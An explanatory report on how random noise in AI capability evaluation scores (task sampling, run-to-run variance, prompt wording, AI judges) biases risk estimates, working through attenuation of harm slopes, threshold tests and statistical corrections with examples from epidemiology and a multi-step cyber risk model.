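# Whether ignoring evaluation noise makes AI risk estimates too low or too high

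## What evaluation noise is and how scores enter an AI risk estimate

An AI risk estimate quantifies the harm that an AI system may do. It can be an expected loss, the probability of some kind of disaster, or the date by which systems with a dangerous ability are likely to exist. Developers and governments use these estimates when deciding whether a model needs extra safeguards. Much of the data comes from capability evaluations, in which a model attempts a fixed set of tasks, such as repairing software or answering questions about biology, and a program, a person or another model grades the results. The score is usually the share of tasks that the model completed.

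That figure contains random error. Testing the same model again, with other tasks of the same kind or another grader, would give a somewhat different figure. It is not obvious whether ignoring this error makes a risk estimate too low or too high. Random error in the scores makes harm seem to rise less steeply with capability than it does, which makes risk look smaller. But it also pushes some harmless models' scores over danger thresholds and exaggerates the best scores, which makes risk look larger.

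### Noise and systematic error

Psychologists met this problem with human exams early in the twentieth century. Their model, classical test theory, treats an observed score as a true score plus an error, and Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, take it as a starting point for AI benchmarks. In symbols:

W = X + U

W is the observed score. X is the model's true capability, meaning the score it would get if the evaluation noise averaged away. U is that noise, the random error that would change if evaluators repeated the test with other tasks, prompts, runs or graders. U averages zero and is uncorrelated with X.

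Systematic error pushes scores in one direction, and repeating the evaluation doesn't remove it. If evaluators fail to draw out a model's full ability because they give it poor tools, every rerun will score too low. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, compares this to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. The chapter's AI example is a language model that grades pairs of answers and favours whichever it sees first. This grader can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, and a second grader with the same bias will agree with it. Evaluators can detect the bias by swapping the order of the answers, but not from consistency statistics.

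Because X is the long-run average score on this particular test, it includes any systematic error. Correcting for noise recovers X but does not reduce the gap between X and what the model could really do.

### Where the noise comes from and how large it is

The choice of tasks is one source of noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. For tasks graded pass or fail, the standard error (the typical size of the random error in an average) is then √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. If a model solves half the tasks, the standard error of its score is 2.2 percentage points on a test of 500 tasks and 5.3 points on a test of 89.

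The formula assumes that tasks are independent, but in many tests they aren't. Reading-comprehension tests ask several questions about the same passage, so a model that misreads the passage loses several points at once. On one such test, DROP, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for this grouping, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula.

Scores also vary because of chance in the model's own behaviour. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults for models to repair. They ran three models, each in two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools), and repeated every configuration ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which in theory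 removes chance from the model's choice of words, did not help. One model still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%, because the hardware and software that run the model are not fully deterministic. Two runs on the same task typically diverge within the first few percent of the text, and the small early difference grows into a different strategy.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, puts these two sources into one equation:

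total variance = variance from questions + variance from answers

The first term, question noise, exists because questions differ in difficulty and another sample would contain easier or harder ones. The second, answer noise, exists because a model gives different answers to the same question. Across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, Wang found that answer noise usually exceeds question noise when two models are compared on the same questions. Much of the question noise cancels in such a comparison because similar models tend to get the same questions wrong. But a risk estimate often requires a single model's score, in which question noise does not cancel.

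How the two terms divide for a single model can be worked out roughly from the SWE-bench data. In one of the configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues ran, the average score was 34.4%, for which the formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points. The standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. So answers account for about half of the variance in that case and questions for the other half. Ten reruns would bring the error down to about 1.6 points, and no number of reruns on the same 500 tasks would take it below 1.5. (A standard deviation from ten runs is itself a rough figure.)

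Studies disagree on how much prompt wording affects scores. Jo and Wilson gave seven small open models reworded versions of eight tasks from two standard benchmarks. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task, the score on the original wording was detectably higher or lower than the average over rewordings, by up to 15 points, with no pattern across models. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a much smaller effect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and all the prompt terms together made up 2.7% of the variance. Messing's models were stronger and the answer format was fixed, which probably explains most of the difference between the studies. A fifth wording omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, which caused many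 responses to be cut off. Had Messing counted those as wrong, the prompt share of the variance would have risen to 70%.

The choice of grader may matter most in safety evaluations. Unlike MMLU, safety benchmarks usually have no answer key, so a person or, often now, a language model has to judge whether each response is unsafe. Messing took prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry body MLCommons, collected responses from four leading models, and had three AI judges rate the 141 items. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result. Disagreement between judges about particular items added 16.7%, and differences in how judges reacted to prompt wording added another 12.4%. Prompt wording on its own contributed less than 0.5%. About 94% of the items were plainly safe, so nearly all of this variance comes from a few borderline responses,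 and three judges are a small sample of possible judges. Still, when Messing dropped any one of the three, the judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83%.

An evaluator who uses one judge and calculates the error from the spread across items cannot detect any of this. In the safety application and a companion one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small, so the correct ones were two to three times as large. Adding items makes the reported interval less reliable, because the interval shrinks while the judge's bias stays the same. Messing shows this with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two models. With one judge and one prompt, intervals that should have contained the right value 95% of the time did so only 78% of the time once the sample reached 2,000 matches.

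The size of the noise also depends on what counts as a repetition. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The engineers kept the model, the scaffold and the tasks the same and changed only the computing resources. Between the tightest and the most generous set-up, the score rose by 6 points. On SWE-bench, five times the memory was worth 1.54 points. Rerunning the test on the same machines will not average this out. For a single laboratory that always uses the same machines, it behaves like systematic error. For an analyst who pools scores from many laboratories, each with its own machines, it behaves like noise. (Terminal-Bench has since calibrated time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0 by Anthropic's method, and reports fewer timeouts.)

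The same goes for prompts and graders. Jo and Wilson call the effect of wording a systematic bias, since a benchmark's author writes every question in much the same style and the errors do not cancel within that benchmark. Under the definition above it counts as noise, because another author's style would have changed the score. Both descriptions are defensible. Adding more questions to the benchmark does not remove the effect, so an analyst who looks only at the number of questions will think the score is more precise than it is.

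### Reliability

Whether a given amount of noise matters depends on how far apart the models are. An error of two points is trivial if true scores run from 10% to 90% and serious if they all lie between 70% and 75%. Reliability expresses this as a ratio, the share of the variance in observed scores across models that comes from true capability:

reliability = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(U))

Reliability ranges from 0, where scores are all noise, to 1, where they have none. The most direct way to estimate it is to test the same models twice and correlate the two sets of scores. The second round has to differ in everything that counts as noise. If evaluators only rerun the same tasks with the same judge, the correlation reflects chance variation in the answers but misses other noise, such as that from the choice of tasks or judge, so the reliability estimate is too high.

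Long tests are more reliable than short ones. If one part has reliability r, a test of K such parts has reliability Kr/(1 + (K − 1)r). In a simulation by Stanford AIMS Lab, a single graded response had a reliability of about 0.09. By this formula, a hundred such responses would have a reliability of about 0.91. The formula covers only errors that are independent from one item to the next, so it does not cover the bias of a single judge.

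Reliability can also be high across a whole group of models but very low among the best ones, which risk estimates mostly concern. When the best models solve nearly every task, their few failures provide little evidence of which is stronger.

The word "reliability" has a second use in the AI literature. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents up to 64 times on each question of two benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES, and obtained reliabilities between 0.30 and 0.77. The lowest was for a GPT-4o agent on the hardest GAIA questions, where about 70% of the variance came from chance differences between attempts. These figures measure how consistently one agent passes some questions and fails others. They don't measure how well a whole test separates one model from another, so they don't belong in the formula above.

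### From a score to a risk number

Analysts turn a score into a statement about risk in four main ways, and noise enters each at a different place.

One way to use scores in a risk estimate is to collect models that have both a score and some measure of harm, such as damage done in simulated attacks, and fit a line relating the two. The steepness of the line, usually with harm on a logarithmic scale, is called the harm slope. Every score used in the fit is noisy.

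Data on harm are scarce, so another way to relate capability to harm is to ask experts how likely an attack is to succeed, or how much damage it would do, given a model at a certain level of capability. Evaluation noise cannot distort the slope of this mapping, because the mapping is not fitted to scores. Noise enters later, when the analyst uses a new model's score to look up the corresponding expert estimate.

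A threshold test is simpler. A developer or regulator sets a capability threshold, a level at which extra safeguards become compulsory, and checks whether the score has reached it. Noise can make the score reach the threshold when it otherwise wouldn't, or miss it when it otherwise would.

The last way is to extrapolate a trend. The analyst plots the scores of successive models against their release dates, fits a line and reads off when the line will reach some worrying level. The noise is now in the scores, which the line predicts, and the release dates are exact, so this changes how the noise affects the slope.

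An analyst can ignore evaluation noise by fitting a line to noisy scores without correcting for the noise, or by treating one model's score as its true capability, which gives a plug-in estimate. An analyst who relies on an elicited mapping fits no line, so they can make only the second mistake. If an analyst makes both mistakes, the errors may partly offset each other.

The third is to report no uncertainty. The central figure may be sound, but the reader cannot tell how far off it might be. Jo and Wilson observe that most evaluations report a figure without any uncertainty. Messing gives SWE-bench as an example and adds that many published intervals count only the variation between reruns on the same tasks. OpenAI uses intervals of this kind in its system cards, the documents that accompany its models, and acknowledges that they can be too narrow. When Messing recalculated the intervals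 for 17 models on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard to allow for different scaffolds, the intervals of every pair of neighbouring models overlapped, including four pairs whose published intervals had not.

In this report, a risk estimate is too low or too high if it is below or above the estimate that an analyst would reach from the same scores and assumptions after modelling the noise correctly. Whether the harm eventually occurs is a poor basis for comparison, because even a correct estimate of a one-in-ten risk would seem too low if the harm occurred and too high if it did not.

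The answer also depends on which quantity is being estimated. The same analysis can give a slope that is too low and a probability that is too high. An analyst who treats a score as exact will set the probability that a model has passed a threshold to one if the score is just above the threshold, which is too high, and to zero if it is just below, which is too low. An estimate of expected harm depends on the shape of the curve relating capability to harm as well as on the score. If the estimate is a date, a forecast that is too late makes the risk look too low.

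### The running example

A single set of numbers makes it possible to compare these cases. Imagine a large group of models and one test, with the following properties:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| True capability, X | normal distribution across models, mean 0, variance 1 |
| Evaluation noise, U | normal distribution, mean 0, variance 1/3 (standard deviation 0.58) |
| Observed score, W = X + U | mean 0, variance 4/3 (standard deviation 1.15) |
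| Reliability | 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 0.75 |
| Harm slope | natural logarithm of harm rises by 1.5 per unit of X |
| Capability threshold | X = 2 |

One unit is the standard deviation of true capability in the group. A model one unit more capable than another is expected to do about 4.5 times as much harm, since e^1.5 ≈ 4.5. The threshold is two units above the average, and about 2.3% of the models have true capability above it.

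The slope of 1.5 is made up for the arithmetic. The reliability of 0.75 is also an assumption, but a plausible one. A test like SWE-bench Verified, with a standard error of about 2 points, has that reliability among models whose true scores have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. This spread is plausible for the leading models, since Anthropic notes that often only a few points separate the top places on such leaderboards. Among all models of the past few years, the standard deviation might be 15 points, in which case the same test would have a reliability of 0.98 and the noise would hardly matter. Including noise from judges or wording would lower both reliabilities.

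The example also uses the same noise level for every model, although the level varies between models in real tests, and it leaves out systematic error. In the example, a model whose score is off by one standard deviation of noise, a common error, has a plug-in harm estimate that is wrong by a factor of about 2.4.

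## How noisy scores flatten the estimated slope from capability to harm

An analyst can estimate the harm slope by fitting a line to models' scores and the harm the models did, for instance in simulated attacks. Noise in the scores makes the line too flat on average, which statisticians call attenuation.

### Why the line is too flat

Suppose that log harm rises in a straight line with true capability:

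log harm = a + bX + e

Here b is the harm slope, 1.5 in the running example, and a is the log harm of a model with average capability. The last term, e, covers everything else that affects harm, such as who uses the model and for what. The analyst cannot see X and has to use the observed score, W = X + U.

Least squares, the standard fitting method, gives a slope equal to the covariance of score and log harm (a measure of how strongly the two vary together) divided by the variance of the score. The noise U has nothing to do with X or e, so it leaves the covariance unchanged:

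Cov(W, log harm) = b Var(X)

But noise spreads the scores out, so their variance grows:

Var(W) = Var(X) + Var(U)

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives:

fitted slope = b × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(U)) = b × reliability

In the running example the fitted slope is 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125.

The models with the highest scores got them partly through capability and partly through luck. Luck on a test doesn't make a model more harmful, so these models do less harm than their scores suggest. Models with the lowest scores have often been unlucky, and they do more harm than their scores suggest. Both effects flatten the estimated slope.

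Because the noise averages zero, the line still passes through the average score and the average log harm, and it pivots around that point. The table shows a model's harm relative to that of an average model, calculated first with the true slope and then by an analyst who applies the fitted slope to the model's true capability.

| True capability | Harm, true slope (1.5) | Harm, fitted slope (1.125) | Error |
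|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.1 times too high |
| −1 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 1.5 times too high |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 1.5 times too low |
| 2 | 20.1 | 9.5 | 2.1 times too low |
| 3 | 90 | 29 | 3.1 times too low |

The flattened slope overstates harm for weak models, which matter little, and understates it for strong ones. At the capability threshold of 2, an analyst who ignores the noise finds a multiplier of 9.5, when the correct figure is 20.1.

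As long as noise in the measure of harm is unrelated to capability, it becomes part of e and makes the estimated slope less precise without biasing it in either direction.

Collecting more models doesn't correct the flattened slope. van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, list the belief that large samples compensate for measurement error as one of five myths among epidemiologists. A larger sample restores some of the statistical power lost to noise, although a study with a very unreliable measure may need 50 times as many subjects. But even with thousands of models, the analyst in the example would still report a slope of 1.125, with a very narrow interval.

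Dropping the weaker models flattens the fitted slope further. If true capability has a standard deviation of 1 across all models but 0.5 among the leading ones, keeping only the leading models lowers reliability to 0.43 and the fitted slope to 0.64. One unit of capability then appears to multiply harm by 1.9, when the true factor is 4.5.

### When the flat line gives the right prediction

The flattened line still correctly predicts average log harm from a noisy score when a new model comes from the same group as the models in the fit and takes the same test with the same amount of noise. Suppose such a model scores 2. Some of that score is probably luck. On average, models with this score have a true capability of 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, so their average log harm is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 above that of an average model. The flattened line gives the same result, 1.125 × 2 = 2.25.

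The two mistakes from the previous section cancel exactly here. The analyst has a slope that is too low and applies it to a score that is too high. Correcting only one of them does damage: a corrected slope of 1.5 times the raw score of 2 gives a log harm of 3, and the estimate of harm is 2.1 times too high. An analyst who corrects the slope must also apply shrinkage to the score, which means moving it towards the group's average in proportion to its unreliability, in this case from 2 to 1.5. (All this concerns the average of log harm. The average of harm itself also depends on how widely models scatter around the line.)

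The cancellation fails when someone reads the slope as the effect of changing a model. A developer may want to know how much more harm a model would do if further training raised its true capability by one unit. This increase contains no evaluation noise, so harm would rise by a factor of 4.5, but the flattened line gives a factor of 3.1.

It also fails when the new model's score is more or less precise than the scores in the fit. Developers may test a model that worries them more thoroughly than the older models in the data set, with more runs and several graders. If that raises the reliability of its score to 0.9, less of a high score is due to luck, and the right log harm for a score of 2 is 1.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 2.7. The old line gives 2.25, so the estimate of harm is too low by a factor of 1.6. If a hasty test lowers the reliability to 0.5, the right log harm is 1.5, and the old line's estimate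 of harm is too high by a factor of 2.1.

For AI, the most important way the old line fails is by understating harm when new models are more capable than old ones, as they tend to be. Suppose a new generation has an average true capability of 2, with the same spread and noise as before. A model from this generation that scores 2 has had no luck on average, because its score matches the group's average. Its expected log harm is 3, but the old line gives 2.25. The gap is the same at every score in the new generation, so the old line understates harm by a factor of 2.1. For a generation with an average of 4, the factor is 4.5. The comparison group is the distribution of true capability that an analyst assumes a model comes from before seeing its score. An analyst who uses last year's models as the comparison group for this year's will treat real progress as luck.

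So the exception applies only when the new model and the test resemble those already studied, but risk estimates are mostly about models more capable than any in the data.

### When noise leaves the slope alone or makes it steeper

Attenuation depends on the noise being unrelated to everything except the score itself. Van Smeden and colleagues list the idea that measurement error always leads to underestimates as another myth, and several of the exceptions they give could easily arise with AI systems.

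Berkson error, named after the statistician Joseph Berkson, doesn't flatten the line. It occurs when true values scatter around a recorded value, whereas in the running example observed scores scatter around true capability. Little, Hamada and Zablotska (2023), in *A generalisation of the method of regression calibration*, give the example of a radiotherapy machine, where the dose that patients receive varies around the setting on the dial. An AI analyst would create Berkson error by replacing each model's test result with a score predicted from its training computation. True capability X is then the assigned score W plus an error U that is unrelated to W, so X = W + U. The covariance of W and log harm is b Var(W), and dividing by Var(W) gives b. Harm scatters more widely around the line, but the estimated slope is right on average.

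The same reasoning applies in radiation research, where computer models often produce many possible doses for each person. Stram, Preston and colleagues (2015), in *Shared Dosimetry Error*, show that using each person's average dose as if it were the true one gives an unbiased slope in large samples. But if the true slope isn't zero, the usual standard errors are wrong.

Noise can make the slope too steep if it is related to the harm. With c for the covariance between U and e, the fitted slope becomes:

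fitted slope = (b Var(X) + c) / (Var(X) + Var(U))

In the running example, a c of 0.5 exactly offsets the attenuation. A larger c makes the slope too steep, and a negative c flattens it more than attenuation alone does. If influences other than capability scatter log harm with a standard deviation of 1.5, a c of 0.5 requires a correlation of about 0.58 between the noise and those influences. That is high, but possible if one AI judge grades both the capability test and the simulated attacks, since a lenient judge could raise a model's results on both.

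Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, compared two scores of how hard an image classifier finds each of its training images. When both scores came from the same training run, their errors had a correlation of 0.28. In a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimated correlation between the scores by 0.15.

Testing models before they do any harm does not rule this out. Van Smeden and colleagues point out that people with a strong family history of a disease may remember that history more accurately and are also more likely to fall ill later. Similarly, evaluators may have better-tuned tools for popular AI models, which raises those models' scores, and popular models also do more harm because more people use them.

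#### Other noisy variables

Analysts often try to separate the effect of capability from other causes of harm, and those other causes are noisy too. Suppose that harm is also proportional to a model's number of users. Let the logarithm of that number have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with true capability, and suppose that developers publish so little that the analyst's user figures have a reliability of only 0.5. When the analyst fits both variables together, the slope for capability depends on which of them contains noise:

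| | Exact user numbers | Noisy user numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact capability | 1.50 | 1.87 |
| Noisy capability | 0.99 | 1.33 |

When only the user numbers are noisy, the fit attributes some of the harm from having more users to capability, so the estimated slope is too steep. When only the capability scores are noisy, the slope is even flatter than the 1.125 of the simple case, because controlling for users removes some of the real differences in capability but none of the noise. When both are noisy, the errors partly offset each other.

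In *Random measurement error*, Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues (2018) worked through three studies of risk factors for heart disease. They found that random error in the risk factor, in a control variable or in both could make an effect look smaller or larger than it was.

#### Curves, jumps and categories

Noise flattens curves even more than it flattens slopes. If log harm accelerates with capability, so that the equation includes an X² term, the noise in the running example multiplies that term's coefficient by the square of the reliability, which is 0.56. Noise also makes sudden jumps look gradual. If harm jumped sharply at a true capability of 2, a plot against observed scores would show a steady climb, with about two-thirds of the rise between scores of 2.0 and 3.3. An analyst could reasonably conclude from such a plot that there was no dangerous level of capability.

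But in some curved models the estimates come out too high. Little and colleagues simulated data sets of 250 cancers each, using the dose groups of atomic bomb survivors and a risk that curved sharply upwards. Analyses that ignored the dose errors overestimated both the linear and the squared term. In many scenarios the predicted relative risk at a dose of 1 gray was more than 50% too high. This is probably because some of the simulated error was common to everyone in a data set. If a data set records every dose at half its true value, the fit needs a squared term four times as large to account for the same cancers. If it records every dose at double its true value, the squared term is a quarter of the right figure, so the average across such data sets is still too high.

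Sorting models into risk tiers can produce errors in both directions at once. If models in the low and middle tiers are equally harmless and only those in the top tier are dangerous, noise will put some dangerous models in the middle tier, which then looks riskier than it is, and some harmless models in the top tier, which then looks safer than it is.

The attenuation formula describes an average over many data sets, so the slope estimated from a single small one can be too high or too low. With 20 models and the same scatter of 1.5 from other influences on harm, about one analysis in seven would estimate a slope above the true 1.5 despite the noise. Readers will see these overestimates more often if only steep, statistically significant slopes are published.

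Of these exceptions, shared graders and poor usage data seem most likely to matter for AI, and both can push the slope up. An analyst who has checked neither should hesitate to call a fitted slope a lower bound. Van Smeden and colleagues advise similar caution in epidemiology.

### Correcting the slope

When the amount of noise is known, the correction is easy. Chen, Gu and Kwon (2026), in *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct the measurement error in regression*, recommend the standard formula:

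corrected slope = fitted slope × Var(W) / (Var(W) − average noise variance)

This is the same as dividing by the reliability. In the running example it gives 1.125 × 1.33 ÷ (1.33 − 0.33) = 1.5.

Chen and colleagues write about research in which economists estimate each teacher's quality from noisy test results and relate it to pupils' later lives. Many of these economists shrink the estimates first and then fit the line to the shrunken figures. When the noise is equal for every teacher, this gives the same answer as the standard formula, because shrinkage turns the noise into Berkson error. When the noise varies, shrinkage works only if the noise level is unrelated to the outcome among teachers of equal quality. AI evaluations could easily break this condition. If developers test models more often when they consider them dangerous, the precision of the scores would be related to harm. The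 standard formula doesn't need the condition, and Chen and colleagues prove that no other method can improve on it in large samples without stronger assumptions.

#### Evidence from blood pressure and radiation

The best-known correction concerns blood pressure. A person's blood pressure varies from day to day, so one reading is a noisy measure of their long-term average. *Blood pressure, stroke, and coronary heart disease* (1990) combined nine studies that followed 420,000 people for an average of ten years, during which 843 had strokes and 4,856 developed coronary heart disease. After correction for this noise, the links between blood pressure and both diseases were about 60% stronger than earlier analyses had found. A 10 mm Hg lower long-term diastolic pressure (the lower number in a reading) was associated with at least 56% fewer strokes and 37% less coronary heart disease. Without the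 correction, the estimated reduction in strokes would have been roughly 40%.

If the error was of the simple kind in the running example, a 60% increase implies a reliability of about 0.63. Researchers find the reliability directly by measuring some people again. *Age-specific association between blood pressure and vascular and non-vascular chronic diseases* describes a Chinese study of 512,891 adults in which staff took new readings from a random sample of 19,788.

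The correction matters less when a measure barely changes. *Atherosclerotic Risk Factors and Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Venous Thromboembolism* followed 5,970 people in Tromsø, Norway. Blood pressure varied little between surveys, and updating each person's reading did not alter the estimated risks. This is weaker evidence than a direct correction because the updated readings reflect change over the years as well as random error.

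Researchers studying atomic bomb survivors have no second measurements of radiation dose. The Life Span Study follows 86,611 people who were in Hiroshima or Nagasaki in August 1945. Scientists estimate each person's dose from where they were, which way they were facing and what shielded them. Pierce, Stram and Vaeth, in *Allowing for random errors in radiation exposure estimates*, report that random errors in these doses lead to underestimates of radiation's effects and distort the shape of the dose-response curve. Their remedy, regression calibration, is a form of shrinkage that replaces each estimated dose with the average true dose of people who have that estimate. They stress that it requires a valid statistical model of the errors. Most public versions of the data now contain doses already corrected this way, according to *Risk of cancer associated with low-dose radiation exposure*.

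Pierce, Preston and colleagues (1991), in *Allowing for Dose-Estimation Errors for the A-Bomb Survivor Data*, found that dose errors create false links between different effects of radiation. Someone whose true dose was higher than the estimate is more likely to suffer several of these effects, and so appears unusually sensitive to radiation. Similarly, AI models that are more capable than their scores indicate could do more harm than expected in, say, both cyberattacks and fraud, and an analyst might mistake this for a general tendency to be dangerous, separate from capability.

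#### Using a second measurement

A second score for each model makes it possible to correct the slope without calculating the noise variance. Suppose that every model has two scores, W₁ = X + U₁ and W₂ = X + U₂, whose errors are unrelated to each other. The only thing the two scores have in common is true capability, so their covariance is Var(X), with no noise in it. The corrected slope is:

Cov(W₂, log harm) / Cov(W₁, W₂) = b Var(X) / Var(X) = b

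Economists call W₂ an instrumental variable. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (Canen and Enamorado, 2026) applies this method to measures from language models and other machine learning. It splits the source material into independent parts, produces a measure from each, and uses one measure as the instrument for another. In the paper's simulations, ordinary regression sometimes gave about half the true effect and sometimes well over it, while the split-sample estimates were often within 0.01 of the true value.

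They then reanalysed a study of more than half a million speeches in the German parliament. A statistical model had rated how typical each speech was of women's speech, and the original study found that speeches on topics more typical of women drew fewer reactions. After the correction, most of the effects were 50 to 100% larger. If the error was simple random noise, that increase implies the ratings had a reliability between 0.5 and 0.67. In a second reanalysis, a language model had classified 418,000 questions and answers between investors and Chinese firms to measure each firm's political risk. The estimated effect of that risk on the firms' spending on poverty relief also grew. No one knows the true effects in either case, so these results show only how much the correction changes the estimates. Whether the corrected estimates are more accurate depends on the assumption that the errors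 are unrelated.

An evaluator could do the same with a capability test by splitting its tasks into two halves. But if the same judge grades both halves, its errors appear in both scores and the correction doesn't remove them. In the running example, if half of the noise variance came from the judge, the corrected slope would be 1.29, still short of 1.5. In the safety benchmark that Messing analysed, judges accounted for most of the variance, so splitting the items would have removed little of the noise. Having a different judge grade each half would work better.

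### How corrections overshoot

Analysts rarely know the reliability exactly, and dividing by an estimate that is too low makes the slope too steep. Li and Ni show how large this error can be, using CIFAR-100, a standard set of labelled images in 100 classes. For each class, they calculated the correlation between their two difficulty scores across about 500 images. Noise in either score shrinks a correlation, so they applied the textbook correction, which divides by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. They had only two training runs to estimate reliability from, and some estimates were close to zero or negative. In 70 of the 100 classes, the corrected correlation was greater than 1 in size, which is impossible, and the largest was about 24,000.

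These scores measured the difficulty of images, and in some classes they were much less reliable than a good capability test would be. But the mathematical problem is general. Li and Ni prove that, under mild conditions, the average squared error of the correction is infinite, even when the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate training runs. This is because an estimated reliability can always fall just above zero, and dividing by it can then give an arbitrarily large value.

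They propose correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper end of each reliability's confidence interval, which makes the correction more likely to be too small than too large. In simulations with a true reliability of 0.2 and 50 units, this rule made no correction 87% of the time and was no better than leaving the correlation uncorrected. With 500 units, it cut the squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. On all 50,000 training images, with different runs for the two scores, it raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.88, while a different estimator gave 0.93.

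Data on AI harm would probably cover far fewer than 500 models. Suppose the analyst in the running example has 20 models and tests each of them twice to estimate reliability. Even if the estimate is exactly 0.75, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.90. The corrected slope could then be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.4, even ignoring uncertainty in the fitted slope. At a capability of 2, those slopes give harm multipliers from about 12 to 130. The correct multiplier of 20 is near the bottom of that range because underestimating reliability raises the slope more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

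If a developer updates a model between the test and the retest, some of the difference in its scores is a real change in capability. Counting that change as noise makes reliability look too low and the corrected slope too steep. But rerunning the same tasks with the same judge misses much of the noise, so the correction is too small.

### What is known about AI

It is unclear whether any public data set relates the harm AI systems have done to their evaluation scores. The measured corrections come from medicine and political science, where ignoring noise can hide a third or more of an effect, but the figure for AI could be quite different. To find it, researchers would need harm records for a good number of models, reliable figures on how many people used each one, and at least two independent scores per model. Harm is also hard to attribute, because a criminal may use several models and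 the victim may never learn which. Simulated attacks give cleaner figures, but they may share graders and tools with the capability test.

When the size of the error is unknown, van Smeden and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis under a range of assumptions about it. An analyst with a fitted slope of 1.125 who considers any reliability between 0.6 and 0.9 plausible would report a harm slope between 1.25 and 1.88. Most of that range comes from the low end of the assumed reliabilities, so even a modest retest that ruled out values below 0.7 would lower the upper limit to 1.61.

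## How a noisy score passes through a multi-step risk model

The most detailed AI risk models rely on experts' estimates of harm instead of a fitted slope. When an analyst enters a real system's score, an error in that score affects every part of the model that depends on it.

### How the models work

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has published one such method. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide it into six steps. The analyst first chooses a scenario, meaning a type of attacker, a target and a form of attack. They break the scenario into factors, estimate each factor for a world without AI, and pick benchmarks that bear on it. Experts then estimate what the factor would be at several levels of benchmark performance. In the last step, a computer combines the estimates:

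harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. The paper divides each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. These steps include getting into a network and moving from one machine to another. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so its probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities.

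The team measures capability with two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. For each benchmark, the team selects five tasks of increasing difficulty and asks experts to suppose that a given task is the hardest one a model can solve more than nine times in ten. For every factor and difficulty level, experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range.

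Nine human experts did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. With ten factors and five levels, each expert had to make, discuss and revise 50 estimates. For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different professional profiles, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. The computer turns every estimate into a probability distribution. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing one value for each factor and multiplying the values together many times over.

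Murray and colleagues ran the cyber models at two levels of AI capability. The first level matched the best systems of late 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. At that level, estimated risk was above the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still at the second level, a system able to solve every task. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

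The late-2025 runs are plug-in estimates because they treat the benchmark scores as exact. On 40 tasks, the standard error is about 8 percentage points for a score of 55% and about 5 for a score of 12.5%. A system with a long-run success rate anywhere between 4% and 27% could plausibly score 12.5%, which is five tasks out of 40. Experts give estimates for only five levels, so a small error in the score often changes nothing, but an error that moves a system to another level changes every factor tied to that benchmark. If the five levels divided Cybench evenly, a system in the middle of one level would have about a one in five chance of scoring in another.

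Researchers have used simpler models for biological risks. In the GovAI report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) converts the results of biological evaluations into risk estimates using historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. Righetti supposes that AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, then estimates how much this would raise the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) forecast the biological risk from language models and the effect of safeguards.

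### Noise in the experts' judgements

Experts assume an exact level of capability when they answer, so the slope estimated from their answers is not subject to attenuation, the bias toward zero caused by noise in measured capability. Errors in the answers do not bias the slope either, as long as they average zero at every level of capability.

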